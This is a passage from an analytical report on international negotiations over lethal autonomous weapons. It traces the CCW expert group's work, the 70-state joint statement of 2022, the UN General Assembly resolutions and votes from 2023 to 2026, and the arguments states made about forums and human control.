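Austria, Brazil and Chile partly avoided the problem by starting from human control instead of the machine. But the Netherlands and Costa Rica, both sympathetic to the idea, had said in 2015 that states still needed to work out what such control meant. By 2021, according to Bruun, delegations seemed to be converging on regulating how armed forces use autonomous weapons, rather than the weapons' level of autonomy, and on prohibiting those that cannot be used in compliance with IHL. The prohibition would require little new of states, since using such weapons would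 already be illegal.

States eventually agreed, provisionally, on a shared description in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), which characterises the weapons as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. They did so while drafting elements of an instrument, which suggests that they could work on the description and the instrument at the same time.

### Whether the CCW could deliver

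The CCW held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016 before its parties set up the GGE. The group was due to meet for ten days in 2017, but its August session was cancelled because some states had not paid their contributions. It first met in November, for five days, about nineteen months after the last informal meeting. In *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, Acheson (2017) reported that most states at the November meeting wanted the 2018 mandate to lead to concrete outcomes.

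In August 2018 the GGE's meeting ran eight hours over time. The group kept its existing mandate but agreed on ten "possible guiding principles". A year later it added an eleventh, on interaction between humans and machines, and the CCW's parties endorsed all eleven in November 2019. Under the Guiding Principles, IHL applies fully, humans remain responsible for decisions to use the weapons, and states must check whether new weapons are lawful. These were useful points of agreement, but they did not forbid any weapon or define how much human control was enough.

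The parties widened the GGE's task in 2019, asking it to consider the "clarification, consideration and development" of a normative and operational framework. They expected recommendations by the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. The pandemic disrupted the group's work in 2020. The group met for 20 days in 2021, more than in any previous year, but agreed on only a few paragraphs. Many delegations saw Russia's opposition as a significant obstacle. The chair issued the more substantial proposals as a summary in the chair's own name, which carried less weight than an agreed text.

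The Review Conference then adopted a compromise mandate for the GGE to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", taking existing CCW protocols into account. The reference to protocols kept a treaty possible, but the mandate did not require negotiations on one. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* (2021), 68 states wanted a legal instrument and a minority, including the United States and Russia, had held the majority "hostage". The majority was perhaps narrower than this implies, since the CCW had about 125 parties and the 68 states would make up only a little over half, even if all of them were parties.

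Defenders of the CCW had a strong argument for negotiating there, because a treaty made elsewhere might attract mostly states that had no plans to build the weapons. Ireland, a critic of autonomous weapons, told the First Committee in 2020 that it was "crucial" for the countries most likely to develop them to take part. France and the United Kingdom still valued the forum's mix of expertise, as they had in 2013, and Finland called it "the only game in town". Cuba, Brazil and China also wanted to negotiate there.

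Human Rights Watch answered with three precedents. States had left consensus forums to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and had used the General Assembly to negotiate the nuclear weapons ban of 2017. The first two treaties had 164 and 110 parties by 2021, and Human Rights Watch argued that the cluster munitions ban had influenced even states that stayed out, such as the United States. The nuclear precedent also shows the drawback of acting without consensus, since no nuclear-armed state voted for the negotiations, which the Assembly approved by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions.

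By 2021, the CCW had kept the major military powers talking but had not persuaded them to accept binding rules. No other forum had tried, so nobody knew whether one would do better or would produce a treaty that those powers did not join. Frustration had spread well beyond the states demanding a ban. In December 2021, 16 states, including Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland, declared that those who invoke a veto should do so "responsibly and seldom".

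Even then, many treaty supporters did not give up on the CCW. Brazil and other states (2025) later said they were ready to negotiate within it. Stop Killer Robots (2026) argues that under Article 8 of the convention a majority of the parties, 65 or more, can convene a negotiating conference open to all states, so that a single objection could not prevent negotiations from starting.

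## The joint statement of October 2022 and the resolution that followed

The GGE met in 2022 under a Brazilian chair and adopted a report, but achieved little else that year. Moyes (2022), in *Ground-breaking UN joint statement on autonomous weapons*, a post for Article 36, treated 2022, like 2021, as a year in which the CCW had failed to make progress. Russia had invaded Ukraine in February, and when the First Committee debated conventional weapons in October, many delegates spent much of their time on the war, including Russia's use of Iranian-made drones.

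Austria responded by collecting support for a joint statement that states from any region could join individually. It coordinated the text and drafted it to appeal widely, leaving open whether the outcome should be a treaty and whether states should work only in the CCW. Campaigners helped recruit states. UNA-UK, a British association that hosts the coordinator of the national campaign, called on the United Kingdom to join, according to its *UK joins states at the General Assembly calling for action*. France announced its support a day early. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 16th meeting* (2022), the French delegate said that the GGE had made progress and identified points of convergence, and that France "therefore" associated itself with Austria's statement.

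Alexander Kmentt, the head of disarmament at the Austrian foreign ministry, read the *Joint Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) to the Committee on 21 October 2022, on behalf of Austria and 69 other states. The text of the statement and the UN's summary of the meeting both carry that date, but Kimball (2022), in *U.S. Joins Call for Limits on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, gives 22 October in one place and 21 October in another.

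### What the 70 states agreed to say

The signatories began by saying that new technologies could help to protect civilians better "in certain circumstances", which was close to what American delegates had argued in Geneva. They then raised humanitarian, legal, security, technological and ethical concerns, and saw an urgent need to adopt "appropriate rules and measures, such as principles, good practices, limitations and constraints". This list was broad enough to cover almost everything governments had proposed since 2013. Governments that wanted a treaty could take "limitations" to mean legal ones, and "good practices" could satisfy those that wanted a code of conduct. The statement does not contain the words "treaty", "legally binding" or "negotiate".

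The statement also omits the phrase "meaningful human control". The signatories instead stressed that human beings must exert "appropriate control, judgement and involvement" in relation to the use of weapons. They acknowledged that states might understand these terms differently, and listed all three rather than choosing between them. On a strict reading, the "and" requires all three, but "appropriate" lets each government decide how much of each is enough.

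In the joint statement, the states also described the purpose of the human role as ensuring that any use of the weapons complies with international law and that people remain accountable for decisions to use force. This is narrower than Heyns's argument that a human being should make the decision to kill. The states came closest to his position when they referred to a recognition that the human element must remain central, but they described this recognition only as "shared by many".

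In the statement's most specific passage, the signatories said that discussion of proposals in the CCW had converged on an approach of prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL and regulating the others. Supporters of a treaty sometimes read more into the statement than the signatories had written. UNA-UK described the approach as based on a "legally binding prohibition", although the signatories had not specified the legal form of a prohibition. Stop Killer Robots' *70 states deliver joint statement on autonomous weapons systems* reported an emphasis on the need for international rules and limits, "including a combination of prohibitions and regulations". The signatories recognised the importance of working on "internationally agreed rules and limits", but as part of a framework that would regulate the weapons "where appropriate and necessary".

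The signatories of the joint statement praised the CCW's work, said that the 2019 Guiding Principles should continue to guide the GGE, and asked the Secretary-General to urge states towards an outcome there. But they also welcomed two planned conferences outside the CCW, one in the Netherlands on the responsible military use of artificial intelligence and one in Costa Rica on the social and humanitarian impact of autonomous weapons. They ended by urging the CCW's parties, "together with all UN Member States", to intensify their consideration of the issue. Dozens of UN members had never joined the CCW, so this wording left room for work in the General Assembly, although the signatories did not propose any.

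### Who joined and who did not

The 70 signatories were 69 UN member states and the State of Palestine, a UN observer that cannot vote on resolutions. About half were European. Every European Union member except Poland signed, as did 27 of the 30 states then in NATO. Fifteen signatories came from Latin America and the Caribbean, but only four from Africa: the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Lesotho, Namibia and Sierra Leone. Of the 16 states that had raised the subject in 2013, all but Egypt, India, Pakistan and South Africa signed.

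The signatories were divided over a treaty, and signing the statement did not bring them any closer. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and South Korea had all resisted one, while Mexico, Costa Rica and Ecuador had called for new rules for years. Among the signatories that addressed the Committee on the same day as Kmentt, New Zealand said that legally binding rules were among the most pressing items, and Guatemala wanted a binding instrument on the use of new technology in weapons. Spain, another signatory, called the CCW the right framework, and South Korea said it remained committed to it, according to the United Nations' *Enough Bullets Made Each Year to Kill ‘Twice the Number of Planet’s Inhabitants’* (2022).

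Russia, China, India and Israel did not join the statement. Neither did Brazil, Cuba or Pakistan, which had sought a treaty, so absence from the statement is not a reliable sign of a government's views. Brazil told the Committee on the same day that it wanted regulation that recognised human control as central. Algeria, which also did not join, called for legally binding instruments.

The day before, Indonesia, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, had gone further than the 70 states, saying that the movement's members in the CCW had agreed on "an urgent need to pursue a legally binding instrument". Those members included Cuba and Pakistan, but also India, which told the Committee a day later that states needed a common understanding of the concepts before taking decisive steps.

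Stop Killer Robots called the joint statement the largest ever made by a cross-regional group in UN discussions of autonomous weapons. The claim is fair for statements that governments join individually, but the Non-Aligned Movement regularly spoke for more states.

### Whether the breadth was worth the vagueness

Moyes argued that the politics around the statement mattered more than its detailed wording. Austria had spoken both for states that wanted a legal instrument and for many NATO members that had so far avoided one. These governments tended to stay in separate groups in the CCW. Article 36 reasoned that if they could join the same statement in New York, agreement was growing despite the deadlock in Geneva, and a wide range of states might come to share a vision of a legal instrument.

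Austria arguably obtained this breadth of support by asking for very little. No signatory had to change its policy. France joined the statement and said in the same speech that states should step up their efforts within the CCW. Kimball notes that the United Kingdom and the United States also supported the GGE's work in their own statements that month, while the Netherlands wanted it to produce "concrete results". The prohibition on which the signatories reported convergence would also require little change from them, because it would mostly repeat existing law.

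The joint statement's content is weak evidence that the United States or France had moved towards a treaty, and Stop Killer Robots itself acknowledged that signatories disagreed about the form a response should take. But the statement showed that governments content with the CCW would support an initiative outside it, provided it did not threaten to replace the CCW. That was useful to Austria and its partners, since a resolution in the First Committee needs only a majority.

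Moyes wanted states to go further. He thought the CCW's annual meeting in November 2022 could not produce a meaningful formal outcome. He thought states should spend 2023 building confidence in a treaty, then choose between a free-standing process and negotiations with a UN mandate. They chose neither that year and took a smaller step.

### From the statement to a draft resolution

The Netherlands and Costa Rica held their conferences in February 2023. At the Costa Rica conference, Latin American and Caribbean governments called for a binding treaty. Luxembourg hosted a conference in April, and Caribbean states met in Trinidad and Tobago in September.

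The GGE also made some progress. Japan welcomed the group's 2023 report because states had reached consensus that these weapons must not be used if they cannot be used in compliance with IHL. This was half of the approach the 70 had described, and this time Russia, India and the other parties outside the 70 had accepted it too. In October, Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly called for new international law, and Guterres asked states to conclude a binding instrument by 2026.

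A cross-regional group of states then prepared draft resolution A/C.1/78/L.56 after consultations in Geneva and New York. Stop Killer Robots (2023) described it as building on the joint statement, and the wording supports this. The sponsors repeated the same five kinds of concern, from humanitarian to ethical, and again acknowledged conferences outside the CCW, the Secretary-General's work on a new agenda for peace, and the contributions of the ICRC and civil society. They also kept the GGE as the main forum, stressing an urgent need to address the weapons "in particular through" that group.

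The draft resolution listed several dangers that the joint statement by 70 states had not mentioned: an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict, and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. But on substance it was even more cautious than the statement, because it left out the approach of prohibiting some weapons and regulating others, and did not call for rules or limits of any kind.

The resolution's practical effect was procedural. The Secretary-General was to ask all member and observer states for their views on how to address the challenges posed by the weapons and on the role of humans in the use of force. He would also invite views from international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, and report to the Assembly in 2024. The separate agenda item for that session also gave states a set time to propose something stronger.

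### How states voted

The Committee approved the draft on 1 November 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Belarus, India, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it. China, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Saudi Arabia, Syria, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates abstained.

None of the 13 states that opposed the draft or abstained had joined the 2022 statement. Among the main states absent from the statement, Russia and India voted no, China and Israel abstained, and Brazil and Pakistan voted yes. Cuba neither opposed the draft nor abstained. The statement had 69 signatories with a vote, so at least 95 of the 164 votes in favour came from states that had not joined it. Austria's list had therefore greatly understated how many governments would support a mild text.

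Before the final vote, the Committee voted separately on 11 paragraphs. No state opposed the paragraph that stressed the role of the GGE. The request for the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them drew the most abstentions, 16. South Africa supported the draft as a whole but abstained on this request because it thought states should respect the integrity of the GGE's work and had already made their views known there. Belarus, Mali and Russia voted against inviting the views of the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry. Only India voted against the paragraph affirming that international law applies to autonomous weapons. Its vote is odd because it regarded existing law as sufficient, and the UN's summary of its explanation gives no reason for the vote.

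The Assembly adopted the draft as resolution 78/241 on 22 December by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Ten fewer states took part than in the Committee, which accounts for most of the fall in yes votes. Higher attendance can also raise the total. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* (Podar, 2024) attributes the Assembly's higher total a year later to new yes votes from five states, including Botswana and Grenada. Small changes between votes are therefore weak evidence of changes in support.

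### The objections

Most of the critics objected to discussing the subject in the General Assembly. Russia called the GGE the only ideal place for it and said that the resolution would undermine the group and fragment the discussion. India warned that parallel mandates would duplicate effort and spending. China said that starting a new discussion in the Assembly would have a negative impact, and Israel opposed creating a parallel forum.

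Several states that voted yes shared this concern. The United States supported the draft because the Secretary-General's reports could be useful, but said it would not support a parallel process or anything else that undermined the GGE's central role. Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea also wanted the GGE or the CCW to remain central.

The resolution by itself hardly justified the alarm, since it provided for a report and an agenda item but no negotiations. The objection was better founded as a prediction, because the Assembly created its own talks a year later. Supporters answered that the CCW left out too many states. Indonesia wanted a dialogue that included states outside the convention, Argentina thought it important to hear from those that did not usually take part, and Brazil expected the GGE to benefit from "the fresher views of a wider audience". Egypt was harsher, blaming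 the GGE's minimal progress on some states' misguided belief that they could keep absolute dominance in this field.

Other objections concerned the text. Iran complained that the sponsors had not clearly defined the weapons, had brought in human rights unnecessarily, and had referred to an event that deliberately excluded some states. China said that the draft confused "lethal autonomous weapons" with "autonomous weapons". The broader term could cover systems that do not kill people, and China had earlier said it would support a treaty only if states first agreed on definition and scope. Türkiye considered weapons without meaningful human control undesirable and contrary to IHL, but thought existing law should be enough to deal with them.

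Russia also defended the weapons themselves, saying they could be more effective than a human operator, reduce errors and help fight terrorists. It said the sponsors had considered only the risks, and it opposed any binding instrument or moratorium. Its confidence in the weapons is hard to reconcile with its 2019 argument that they were still too undefined to regulate.

### From 2024 to 2026

The Assembly returned to the subject each year. The table gives the Committee's results for these years as votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. The results come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

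| Session | First Committee | General Assembly | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | 78/241 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | 79/62 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | 80/57 |
| 2026 | 163 in favour | – | – |

Support for the resolutions stayed roughly level while their requests grew. The 2024 resolution created a new forum for discussion under UN auspices (Human Rights Watch, *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations*, 2024), and in May 2025 the Assembly held its first meeting on the subject in New York, open to all states. The 2025 resolution called on the CCW's parties to work towards completing the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, a first step towards talks on a possible treaty, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*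 (2026).

At the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, but the parties agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules, according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026). Activists accused Russia and the United States, a signatory of the 2022 statement, of blocking stronger language. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, said that the parties had dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence (Deen, *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). Rauf thought that the states keenest on binding rules were increasingly prepared to pursue them outside the CCW, but that much would depend on what the next two years of talks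 produced.
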